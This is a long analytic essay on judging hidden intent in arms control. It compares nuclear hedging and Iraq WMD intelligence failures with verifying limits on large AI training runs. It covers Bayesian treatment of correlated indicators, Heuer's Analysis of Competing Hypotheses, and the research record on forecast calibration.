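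American officials took a position between the two when the Senate considered the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, testified that facts showing that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach, but that enriching uranium or stockpiling bomb material for a peaceful programme under inspection would not. On this view, a hedger is in breach only if someone can prove that its purpose is to acquire a bomb, and a government that has not decided whether to build one may have no such purpose.

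A hedger can also leave the treaty lawfully, with three months' notice, if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. On 12 November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, urged the country's leadership to consider withdrawing, according to *AP*, a Russian-language report by The Insider. On the permissive reading, a government could prepare everything short of a weapon, give notice and then build one without breaking the treaty.

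Carlson would rather not depend on judging motives after the fact. He favours shared fuel plants, and also suggests that the UN Security Council could assess national enrichment and reprocessing programmes in advance, although he admits that a country could win approval and then change course.

### Hedging with AI

A country needs years of specialised construction to become a latent nuclear power, but an AI developer can acquire latent military capability through ordinary business, because a model trained to write emails and code can also learn to sort intelligence reports. Fine-tuning Llama to make ChatBIT, the Chinese military model, probably took only hours on one chip. Collecting data and testing the result would take longer, perhaps weeks for software and a year or more for a weapon that contains the software.

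Carlson's time test is nearly useless for AI because almost every large AI developer would be only weeks away from some military use. Being able to convert quickly is only weak evidence that a developer plans to, so analysts would have to look for actual preparations.

AI also has no close equivalent of bomb material to measure. Nuclear inspectors have agreed thresholds for concern, such as 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and a government needs an industry to produce that much. Chips can be counted, but they don't become more military as they accumulate. Trained models can be copied at almost no cost, and there is no agreement on how capable a model must be to count as dangerous.

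A rule that limits computing comes closer to the nuclear case. Under the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, a developer could lawfully train a model to 9 × 10²³ FLOP, with the inspectors' approval, and save it. That model would have had 90% of the training the ceiling allows, much as uranium enriched to just under 20% has already had about 90% of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. Their separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training would let the developer add only the last 10%. But a saved model fits on a few disks, so inspectors who knew about the original could not be sure how many copies existed or where they were.

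Deliberate hedging would show up mainly as spending on readiness that the owner has no current use for.

- **Prepared conversion plans.** Analysts might find a written schedule for switching a cluster to a banned task, code already tested at small scale, or a finished data set that no current product needs. A rehearsal would be stronger evidence than a document, because organisations write many plans that they never intend to carry out.
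- **Idle reserve compute.** Spare chips alone are weak evidence. They are more suspicious if a contract lets a ministry take them over within days. The wiring matters too. Spare capacity for customers can be spread over many sites, while a large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips.
- **Cleared staff on standby.** Security clearances can take many months, so a company may obtain them early for ordinary defence work. Clearances and retainers for a whole training team with no classified contract would be harder to explain.

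None of these signs shows that a government has decided to break an agreement. Some governments prepare openly because they fear that others will break it first. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992 and signed a test-ban treaty in 1996, but for decades afterwards it openly kept its Nevada site ready to resume testing within a set period. Rivals can tell from a declared plan like this how much warning they would have, so it is less worrying than a similar plan that inspectors find by accident.

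Open preparation is still risky if everyone does it. Carlson warns that if several countries hedge at once, they could start a virtual arms race that quickly becomes a real one. With AI this could happen faster, because a rival might have only weeks to decide whether a change in how a cluster is used is routine or the start of a breakout.

The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid the gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty by stating which preparations they forbid. A general ban on preparing to break the rules would again leave inspectors guessing at motives. Inspectors could more easily check specific limits, such as a cap on idle clusters above a certain size, a duty to declare models saved close to the ceiling, or a minimum notice period before any cluster changes its declared use.

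## Combining weak indicators into one judgement

Spare chips, a defence contract and a refusal to let outsiders inspect financial records all have innocent explanations, so an analyst seldom has one decisive sign. More often, the analyst has to judge several weak signs together.

Suppose an agreement forbids training large models to choose targets for weapons, and the company with 100,000 H100 chips from the earlier example says it only runs models for customers. Analysts in a rival country have noticed five things about the company. All the likelihood ratios and probabilities in this example are illustrative.

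| What the analysts noticed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Capacity: more chips than its customers seem to need | 3 |
| Procurement: chips bought through newly founded intermediaries | 2 |
| Military ties: a defence contract | 1.2 |
| Secrecy: a refusal to show records of its jobs | 1.5 |
| Specialised data: a purchase of labelled images of military vehicles | 2 |

### Multiplying the ratios

An analyst can combine several signs with Bayes' rule by multiplying the prior odds by each sign's likelihood ratio. The five ratios multiply to 21.6. If 5% of comparable programmes are prohibited, the prior odds are 1 to 19, so the posterior odds are 21.6 to 19, a probability of about 53%. The strongest sign alone would give only 14%. If the base rate were 1%, all five signs together would give about 18%.

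Multiplying the signs' likelihood ratios is valid only if, once an analyst knows whether a programme is prohibited or permitted, seeing one sign does not make another more likely. Signs of purpose often do not meet this condition.

### One cause behind three signs

Suppose the company fears that export controls will soon cut off its chip supply. It buys more chips than it needs now, orders through intermediaries to get them faster, and tells outsiders little so that officials and competitors don't notice. Stockpiling would then explain the excess capacity, the indirect purchasing and the secrecy.

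The second and third signs add little in that case. If 75% of prohibited programmes and 50% of permitted ones refuse to show their records, refusal has the ratio of 1.5. But if stockpiling is common, permitted companies with spare chips will be more secretive than other permitted companies, and perhaps 75% of them refuse too. Once analysts know about the spare chips, the refusal has a ratio of 75 ÷ 75 = 1. The right ratio for a second sign is the one among programmes that already show the first.

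If the three signs share a cause completely, the analyst should count them as one sign with a likelihood ratio of 3. The product of the ratios then falls from 21.6 to 7.2, and the probability falls from 53% to about 27%. With a 1% base rate, the probability falls from 18% to 7%.

A real case would probably lie between these results, because not every stockpiler uses intermediaries or keeps quiet. If procurement still had a ratio of 1.3 and secrecy 1.1, the probability would rise from the 5% base rate to about 35%. The analyst has to estimate how much the indicators overlap, and that estimate can matter more than any single ratio.

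Signs can also strengthen each other. In this example, a defence contract has a ratio of 1.2 and the images have a ratio of 2, which gives 2.4 when multiplied. If analysts learned that the contract paid for the images, the pair should probably have a higher ratio than that, since fewer permitted companies would show that combination. Dalton and colleagues treated simulation codes and neutron calculations this way in their nuclear firewall.

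### One source behind several reports

Double counting also happens when several reports repeat one source. Suppose three newspapers write about the company's purchase of military images, all relying on the same leaked invoice. An analyst who counted each article separately would multiply the odds by 2 three times instead of once, raising the probability from 27% to 60%.

Before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies had trouble telling whether reports were independent. The WMD Commission (2005), which President George W. Bush had appointed to investigate, found them "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. According to its *Case Study* of Iraq, virtually all the information about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. Analysts reading CIA reports from human sources often could not tell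 whether the reports came from one informant or several. The president's daily briefing made matters worse, because frequent items on the same subject looked like confirmation even when they had a single origin.

Withdrawing a bad report was also hard. The Defense Intelligence Agency had decided that another informant was a fabricator but did not recall his reports, and analysts kept using them for months.

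Lord Butler's committee, which reviewed British intelligence on Iraq in 2004, found similar weaknesses. According to the extracts in Fox News' *Raw Data*, Britain had few primary human sources in Iraq, and its other intelligence did not generally confirm their reports. Checks after the war cast doubt on a high proportion of those sources.

### Judgements stacked on judgements

The WMD Commission calls it "layering" when analysts build one judgement on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. The October 2002 estimate put Iraq's chemical weapons at up to 500 tonnes, largely because Iraq could not account for old stocks and had the capacity to make more. Analysts then concluded that Iraq had added much of this stockpile in the past year, because satellite images showed what they took to be chemical weapons moving through ammunition depots. A later review found that the activity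 was unrelated to chemical weapons.

Layering also spread from one subject to another. A senior analyst told the commission that his colleagues on chemical weapons (CW) had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little of a programme. After Curveball's reports arrived, they reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons (BW), it was probably hiding chemical ones too. "Much of the CW confidence was built on the BW confidence," he said.

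The assessment of Iraq's drones had three layers:

1. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had tried to turn a MiG-21 fighter into an unmanned aircraft for spreading biological agents.
2. Analysts judged that a later project, an unmanned version of the L-29 training jet, was its successor and had the same purpose.
3. When the L-29 project ran into trouble after a crash in 2000, they reasoned that Iraq's new small drones might be the replacement and so would also carry biological agents.

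The October estimate concluded that this was "probably" the drones' purpose, although only one informant had reported this directly. If, for example, each of three links in a chain is 70% likely given the earlier ones, the whole chain has only a 34% chance of holding, well short of "probably".

Air Force intelligence disagreed with the estimate. It pointed out that any drone could deliver such agents, but thought this was probably not why Iraq was building them. After the war, investigators concluded that the drones were for reconnaissance and electronic warfare. The commission notes that the agencies described the drones' technical capability accurately but got their purpose wrong.

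A single purchase also led analysts to fear that Iraq might use drones against the United States. An Iraqi buying agent had asked a distributor for autopilots and mapping software that covered the 50 American states. Since the maps were useless anywhere else, the October estimate treated the order as a strong sign of Iraqi interest in American targets. The agent said he had misunderstood what was in the package. A CIA analyst first thought he was lying, because the website listed the software on a different page from the autopilots, but then found that an earlier version of the site had offered them as the agent described. By March 2003 the CIA was unsure whether the order had been deliberate.

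An AI analyst could easily repeat this sequence. In one report it might judge that the company's intermediary probably belongs to the army. In a second it might take that as established and conclude that the spare chips are for military work, and in a third it might add that the images show what kind. To avoid this, it would have to state in each report how likely the earlier judgement was and lower its confidence in the new one accordingly.

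### Evidence that ought to be there

All five signs in the example are signs the analysts saw. Most large companies show some suspicious signs, so a list that leaves out the signs that were absent will make nearly all of these companies look worse than they should.

Suppose that 40% of prohibited programmes advertise for weapons specialists, compared with 10% of permitted ones, and that this company has not. The likelihood ratio for the absence of such adverts is 60 ÷ 90, or about 0.67, which lowers the probability that the programme is prohibited from 27% to 20%.

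An inspection is a stronger test. If inspectors would miss a prohibited training run 30% of the time and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, which lowers the probability from 27% to about 10%. An analyst who had mistakenly multiplied all five ratios would still estimate 25% after the same inspection.

How much a missing sign counts depends on how easily the company could hide it. If the company had a month to clear its machines and inspectors would miss 90% of violations, finding nothing would lower the 27% estimate only to 25%. In 1998 American agencies reported no indication that India would soon test a nuclear weapon, and India then tested several. India had reason to hide its preparations, because other governments would have pressed it to stop. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, thought that anyone about to write "there is no evidence" should first ask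 whether evidence would be visible if the suspicion were true.

### Competing hypotheses

An analyst has to think of stockpiling before adjusting for it. In Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, the usual habit is to pick the likeliest explanation, look for support, and stop when there seems to be enough. The trouble is that much of this support may fit other explanations equally well. Heuer's remedy is a procedure that he calls *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, which has eight steps:

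1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who think differently. Here they might be prohibited training, stockpiling, permitted defence work and ordinary cloud business. An explanation should stay on the list until something counts against it, even if nothing yet supports it.
2. List the evidence, including the analysts' own assumptions and anything missing that should be there.
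3. Draw up a table of evidence against explanations, and take one item at a time, asking how well it fits each explanation.
4. Reword or add explanations, and delete evidence that does not help to choose between them.
5. Try to disprove each explanation. The one with the least evidence against it ranks first, however much evidence favours another.
6. Find the few items that decide the ranking, and consider what would change if one were wrong or if someone had planted it.
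7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not only the leading one.
8. Write down what future observations would change the judgement.

The third step for the company might produce this table.

| Evidence | Prohibited training | Stockpiling | Permitted defence work | Ordinary cloud business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare chips | Fits | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| Intermediaries | Fits | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |
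| Defence contract | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Refusal to show records | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Military images | Fits | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts |

The contract and the refusal fit every explanation, so they don't help in choosing between them. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not with what. Prohibited training ranks first because it is the only explanation that doesn't conflict with any of the evidence.

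The fourth step changes that, because a company could be stockpiling chips and also doing permitted defence work, which would fit all five signs too. The evidence in the table cannot distinguish this combination from prohibited training, so analysts would need new evidence, such as an inspection or the terms of the defence contract.

The table is also weak because it contains no base rates. Prohibited training fits everything partly because a careful cheat could produce almost any evidence. The combined explanation fits partly because it assumes two things, which also makes it less likely before any evidence is considered. Analysts can allow for this by adding base rates to the list of evidence. Heuer also suggests replacing each entry with the probability of seeing that item of evidence if the explanation were true. That makes the table a Bayesian calculation with four explanations instead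 of two.

Counting conflicts also does not show when several signs share a cause. Heuer treats the ranking as rough and leaves the final judgement to the analyst. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues more broadly that his approach deals with psychological bias but neglects errors of logic. Psychologists including Dhami et al. (2019) have tested the procedure in experiments.

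The procedure might still have helped with Iraq. The CIA had discussed other uses for the drones in 2001, but the October estimate gave those uses little attention because it covered ways of delivering weapons of mass destruction, not drones in general. Its title, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, assumed that the programs were continuing. A report titled "Prohibited AI training at foreign data centres" might leave out stockpiling for the same reason.

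Butler's committee also criticised how British analysts handled alternative explanations, especially for chemical and biological weapons. It thought these assessments leaned towards the worst case and applied a different burden of proof to Iraq's declarations. openDemocracy, a British website, notes that the committee thought better of the nuclear assessments, and that a key reason it gave was that chemical and biological materials have both civilian and military uses. This is a bad sign for judgements about AI, which has even more civilian uses.

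### Putting the result into words

Once analysts have a probability, they have to report it to people who may act on it. American intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. The directive, better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, gives seven terms for probability, each with a fixed range.

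| Term | Range | Results in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 7%, 10%, 18% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 27% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 53% |
| Likely | 55–80% | |
| Very likely | 80–95% | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | |

Fixed ranges prevent a misunderstanding Heuer described, in which "probably true" could mean anything from 55% to 85%. They also show how much the judgement depends on the overlap between signs. Given the same evidence, two analysts who assumed different amounts of overlap would reach different conclusions, one reporting a roughly even chance of prohibited training and the other calling it unlikely. Even "unlikely" may reassure readers too much, since at 27% more than one such company in four would be breaking the agreement.

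ODNI keeps likelihood separate from confidence, which is how far analysts trust the basis for their judgement. It forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University reports that such sentences had confused senior readers. It adds that guidance on confidence levels puts most weight on the quality of the sources, and sometimes also includes the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the risk of deception.

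In the example, an analyst might write that prohibited training is unlikely, then state in a separate sentence that confidence is low because nobody has seen the company's workloads and the result depends on a guess about stockpiling. ODNI also tells analysts to state such assumptions openly and explain what would follow if they were wrong. Here, if the guess about stockpiling were wrong, the judgement would move to a roughly even chance.

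Where a caveat appears can matter as much as its wording. The October 2002 estimate stated on page 13 that the agencies knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 war, but by then it had twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. In Britain, a government dossier published in September 2002 combined intelligence assessments with the case for action. The Iraq Inquiry agreed with Butler that this was a mistake, because the assessments used careful language to avoid putting too much weight on the evidence, and a document that argues for a policy is quite different.

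### Where the ratios come from

Published figures on hidden AI capacity are still of little use for filling in ratios like those in the example. Koopmanschap and Barten give some of the most detailed figures, but they estimate how well outsiders can find chips, not how likely an owner is to be breaking an agreement. They trace chips to owners and judge that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. They assume that only specialised AI chips matter, leaving out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and ignore legal and political obstacles.

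Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. The ratios for the other signs would have to come from experts, who will disagree. Dalton and colleagues consulted specialists from different technical and national backgrounds partly for this reason.

An analyst can at least show how much the disagreement matters. If experts put the ratio for spare chips anywhere between 2 and 4, the 27% becomes a range from 20% to 34%. This applies Heuer's sixth step with numbers. Reporting the range would be more honest than reporting a single figure, although it still leaves out uncertainty about the base rate.

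### After the list becomes public

The ratios also change once companies know what analysts are looking for. Suppose 40% of prohibited programmes and 20% of permitted ones buy military images openly, which gives the ratio of 2. If half of the prohibited programmes that buy openly switch to buying secretly, both rates are 20% and the ratio falls to 1. The probability that the company's programme is prohibited should then be 16%, but an analyst who keeps using the old ratio will still report 27%.

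An honest company can also adapt if it learns that buying through intermediaries looks suspicious, by ordering directly from the manufacturer, often at little cost. Companies that still use intermediaries would then deserve more suspicion than before. Publishing a sign therefore strengthens it if honest companies can avoid it more easily than violators can, and weakens it otherwise.

Dalton and colleagues considered how to stop governments from gaming the firewall. They thought its breadth would help, since a government would have to disguise many activities over several years. They also suggested publishing the general principles while withholding some details, but accepted that this secrecy might weaken deterrence, because governments would not know what others were watching for.

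### When a false alarm is acceptable

How sure analysts need to be depends on what their government will do with the answer. Let C be the harm of acting against an innocent company and B the benefit of acting against a guilty one. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of guilt exceeds C ÷ (C + B).

Suppose that questioning an innocent company does 1 unit of harm and questioning a guilty one brings 19 units of benefit. Questioning is then worthwhile if the probability of guilt is above 5%. If penalizing an innocent company does 9 units of harm and penalizing a guilty one brings 1 unit of benefit, the threshold for a penalty is 90%. The results in the example range from 7% to 53%, so all of them justify questioning the company but none justifies a penalty. The dispute about stockpiling would affect whether to take an intermediate step, such as halting chip sales to the company, if that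 step were worthwhile above 40%.

For these reasons, Dalton and colleagues tolerate false alarms from the firewall and think its users can work with incomplete information, as long as it shows a reliable trend. Scher makes a similar argument about lie detectors, which scientists have not established as reliable for screening staff. He thinks even an unreliable signal could be useful if it only prompts further investigation.

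Even so, at 27%, 73 of every 100 companies that receive a question would be innocent, so the question has to do them little harm. If answering it meant exposing trade secrets, the harm might rise from 1 unit to 10 and the threshold for asking from 5% to 34%, so asking would no longer be worthwhile at 27%. Announcing the suspicion publicly could have the same effect, since customers and investors may leave before the company has answered.

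## How accurate such judgements have been

The thresholds in the last example, 5% for questioning a company and 90% for penalising it, are useful only if analysts are right in about nine of every ten cases they rate at 90%. Researchers have checked this by comparing old intelligence estimates with what historians later learned, by scoring forecasts, and by running experiments on analysts and officials. The results vary a good deal, partly because the studies measured different things.

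### Counting errors about nuclear programmes

The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount made the best-known count of American errors in judging nuclear weapons programmes. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference version of their work, covers 16 of the 25 states that scholars think tried to develop nuclear weapons. The United States overestimated these programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. In *Weapons grade* (2010), a University of Chicago magazine article, Koch reports nine overestimates among the 16, including those of Libya, North Korea and Iran.

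Montgomery and Mount blame policy above all. Koch gives North Korea as an example. American warnings about a uranium enrichment programme there grew more ominous in the early 2000s, as relations between the two countries worsened, and in 2010 Montgomery thought the warnings looked dubious. That November, North Korea showed a visiting American nuclear scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges. The hall makes the warnings harder to count as an error, though it doesn't prove they were right when officials made them. Views of how accurate a judgement about a secret programme was can change as more is learned about the programme.

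Alexander Bollfrass, who studied American, British and German archives from the Cold War, got almost the opposite result. He wrote in Good Authority, a political science website, that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

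The two counts contradict each other less than they seem to. Montgomery's gives one verdict per country, while Bollfrass's is a share of individual estimates, so a country that analysts judged correctly many times counts for more in his. Montgomery and Mount also looked only at countries suspected of seeking a bomb, which leaves out false alarms about countries that never wanted one. No count can include undiscovered programmes.

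Miller (2021) examined how well American agencies judged other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966, a narrower question that is closer to the one about AI. He counted a judgement as correct if the agencies gave an event more than even odds and it happened within the period they specified, usually ten years, or if they gave it less than even odds and it did not. Close to 80% of the 199 judgements he could score this way were correct. Another 54 were too vague to score because they used words such as "could" or "might".

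The judgements can be separated by period and by what the agencies predicted, using the percentages in the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*. The last row shows the score for always predicting that the country would not seek a bomb.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted that a country would seek a bomb | 14 of 32 correct | 43 of 51 correct |
| Predicted that it would not | 7 of 11 correct | 92 of 105 correct |
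| All predictions | 49% correct | 87% correct |
| Always predicting that it would not | 58% correct | 64% correct |

In the late 1950s the agencies did worse than this simple rule, mainly because they repeatedly predicted bombs in countries that never built them. At least twice each, they wrongly judged that Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany intended to build weapons. By 1960 they had mostly stopped making this mistake, which fits Bollfrass's finding that underestimates have been the main error since the 1960s.

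Miller credits the improvement to learning from early failures. The appendix tests several other explanations and finds them weaker. President Kennedy made the spread of nuclear weapons a higher priority, but accuracy had already risen by 1960, before he took office. The first American spy satellites photographed other countries' nuclear sites, not those of the allies about whom the estimates improved. The agencies did not become vaguer to protect their record either, since the share of unscorable judgements was slightly lower in the 1960s. If Miller is right, accuracy depends on analysts finding out fairly soon that they were wrong. The agencies could find out because they assessed the same countries again every year or two.

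### Right about capability, unsure about intent

Bollfrass's *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* compared American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. Only a minority were clear overestimates. Analysts usually described a country's existing capabilities accurately, and they admitted ignorance far more often about its intentions than about its capabilities.

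In 1969 British intelligence thought India was unlikely to start a weapons programme within five years and promised policymakers six months' warning of an atmospheric test. India exploded its first nuclear device, underground, in May 1974, and neither Britain nor the United States gave any warning. Both had largely assumed that India would not use plutonium from reactors that foreign suppliers had sold it for peaceful purposes. British analysts considered it possible that India would evade the controls on its Canadian reactors, but deleted that judgement before sharing the assessment with allies.

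After India's test, American agencies made the opposite mistake. They thought India was more likely than not to build an arsenal and might already have begun, but India did not decide to build one until 1989. Bollfrass thinks the agencies were partly overcompensating for having missed the test.

All three countries' assessments of Argentina failed to mention a secret uranium enrichment plant that its government began in 1978. A former Argentine official recalled that an American attaché had asked to inspect the site after seeing satellite images, and that the Argentines misled him with a staged visit in which "everything was camouflaged". The CIA later claimed to have known about the plant since 1981, although its earlier assessments had not mentioned it.

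Yet the agencies mostly judged Argentina's intentions fairly. Historians still disagree about them, but Bollfrass thinks Argentina probably never meant to build a bomb and hid the plant out of nationalist defiance of American policy. An analyst who had discovered the plant in 1979 would have known more than other analysts, but might well have judged Argentina's intentions less accurately. Bollfrass found that more information about intentions did not reliably make assessments more accurate.

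In his wider study, estimates were more accurate where international inspections were stricter, even though inspectors checked only declared sites. They were less accurate for large, complex programmes and for those that relied heavily on imports. This is discouraging for AI, because the most important AI programmes are large and most countries import their chips.

Counts of past intelligence errors may omit some underestimates, because small programmes may have begun and ended without anyone outside noticing. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, traced the development of gas centrifuges in twenty countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he concluded that 14 had acquired them with minimal technical and human resources, which many developing countries could now match. Kemp was studying export controls, not intelligence errors, but a programme that needs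 so few people could escape notice.

### Forecasts that turn out right or wrong

The most favourable evidence comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored 1,514 forecasts that Canadian analysts had made over about six years. The analysts were good at telling events that would happen from those that would not. Their forecasts were also well calibrated, meaning that events they called 75% likely happened about 75% of the time. Most of the remaining error was underconfidence, such as giving a 75% chance to events that happen 90% of the time.

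Mandel and Barnes (2017) reported much the same for 2,013 forecasts in a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They tested whether the analysts had done well because the questions were easy, and found no support for this. The analysts did as well on the key judgements in their reports as on the rest.

However, these forecasts are a poor guide to judgements about hidden purpose. In Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, Mandel quotes a forecast that two countries were very unlikely to decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. After six months, the analyst can see whether a war has started and learn from the result. An analyst who judges that a data centre is secretly training a prohibited model may never find out whether they were right. The owner will deny it whether or not it is true, and inspectors may never get in. If they do get in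 and find nothing, the analyst may have been wrong, or the owner may have moved the work.

Scoring also leaves out the vaguest forecasts. For their follow-up, Mandel and Barnes extracted 3,622 forecasts from the reports but could convert only 2,013 of them (56%) into probabilities. If analysts are vaguest about the hardest questions, and questions about intentions are among the hardest, the published scores will overstate analysts' accuracy.

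Canada may also be unusual. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 forecasts by American intelligence analysts and found them poorly calibrated overall, overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts, so there are few other results to compare. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) note that American agencies grade how analysts write their reports and investigate notable failures. Neither practice measures how often the agencies are right, and investigations such as those into Iraq begin with a case that went wrong.

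### How sure officials are

Officials receive analysts' reports and add their own judgements. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were studying at four colleges for mid-career staff. More than 90% of most classes took part. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

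The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they thought 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and statements they thought 10% likely were true 32% of the time. The first error is larger, so they were especially prone to believing false statements. They did about as well as members of the public who took one of the same surveys online.

In the last section's penalty example, penalising an innocent company does 9 units of harm and penalising a guilty one brings 1 unit of benefit. If a government penalises 100 companies that it judges 90% likely to be guilty, and that judgement is accurate, the harm and the benefit are both 90 units. If only 57 of the 100 are guilty, the harm is 387 units and the benefit is 57.

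Friedman's figures probably exaggerate the problem for finished assessments, because officials put less effort into a survey than into a real case, and no colleague checks their survey answers. He presents the results as a measure of intuition, which is where real judgements start. Two minutes of training noticeably reduced the overconfidence, although analysts of secret programmes, unlike officials in a survey, do not learn the correct answers at once.

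### Testing the procedure for competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach structured techniques to counter such biases. One of the best known is Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the eight-step procedure applied in the last section to the company with 100,000 chips.

Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses in 2019 by randomly assigning 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. The trained analysts did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and more prone to error.

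In a 2018 study by Mandel and two colleagues, analysts judged which group a person belonged to from a list of characteristics, a problem with a mathematically correct answer. Those who had just learned Heuer's procedure were better at recognising which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used any method they liked. The researchers reduced the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts.

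Martha Whitesmith tested the version taught by the British Cabinet Office and likewise found no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that agencies should test such techniques rigorously. It also argues that the common defence of an imperfect technique, that it is better than nothing, is probably wrong.

These experiments are small and do not test everything the procedure is for. An experiment that gives people the full list of possible answers cannot show whether the procedure helps them think of explanations they had overlooked, which Heuer intended it to do. The results are a good reason not to trust a conclusion just because an analyst filled in the table, but a weak reason to stop listing alternative explanations.

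AI assistance has had more promising results, at least for ordinary forecasts. In a 2024 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 991 people answered six forecasting questions with the help of a language model. Those with a strong model were roughly a quarter more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no numerical predictions, even when the researchers had instructed the strong model to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Today's models are far more capable. But as with the Canadian forecasts, everyone could soon check the answers, and nobody has shown a similar gain for judgements about a programme's hidden purpose.

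### Searching 200 sites

False alarms are a bigger problem when violations are rarer than the 5% assumed in earlier examples. Suppose an agreement covers 200 data centres, 2 of which are doing prohibited work. Analysts combine all their indicators into one test that catches 80% of prohibited sites and wrongly flags 10% of permitted ones. A flag from this test has a likelihood ratio of 8, higher than that of any of the five signs in the last section.

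| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited sites | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Permitted sites | 19.8 | 178.2 | 198 |
| All sites | 21.4 | 178.6 | 200 |

On average, the analysts would flag about 21 sites, and fewer than 2 of the flags would be right, so a flagged site would have only a 7.5% chance of being prohibited. The test would classify about 90% of all sites correctly, but an analyst who called every site permitted would be right 99% of the time and miss every violation. A record of "90% correct" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how rare the violations were.

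Reducing false alarms would help more than catching more prohibited sites. If the test caught every prohibited site, the chance that a flag was right would rise only to about 9%. If it still caught 80% but wrongly flagged 5% of permitted sites instead of 10%, the chance would rise to 14%.

The analysts could also apply a second test, equally accurate and based on different evidence, to the 21 flagged sites. Both tests would flag about 3 sites, each with a 39% chance of being prohibited. But the two tests together would miss 36% of violators, compared with 20% for the first test alone. If both relied on signs with a common cause, the second would remove fewer false alarms.

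The test is more useful for setting sites aside. Only about 1 in 450 of the unflagged sites would be prohibited, so inspectors with time for 25 visits should start with the flagged ones.

### Measuring error rates for AI

The 80% and 10% in this example are invented. No one has real figures because there are no resolved AI cases to score. Figures from nuclear cases are a doubtful substitute because they come from a few dozen countries that analysts watched for decades.

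Analysts could estimate the false-alarm rate now by applying their indicators to 200 existing data centres. No agreement currently limits large training runs, so every site they flagged would be a false alarm. The estimate would be approximate, because owners might behave differently once an agreement was in force.

The catch rate is harder to measure. A government could ask one team to hide a mock training project in its own data centres and another team to find it from outside. This exercise would probably overstate the share of real violators that analysts could catch, because the hiding team would have less time and weaker motives than a real violator.
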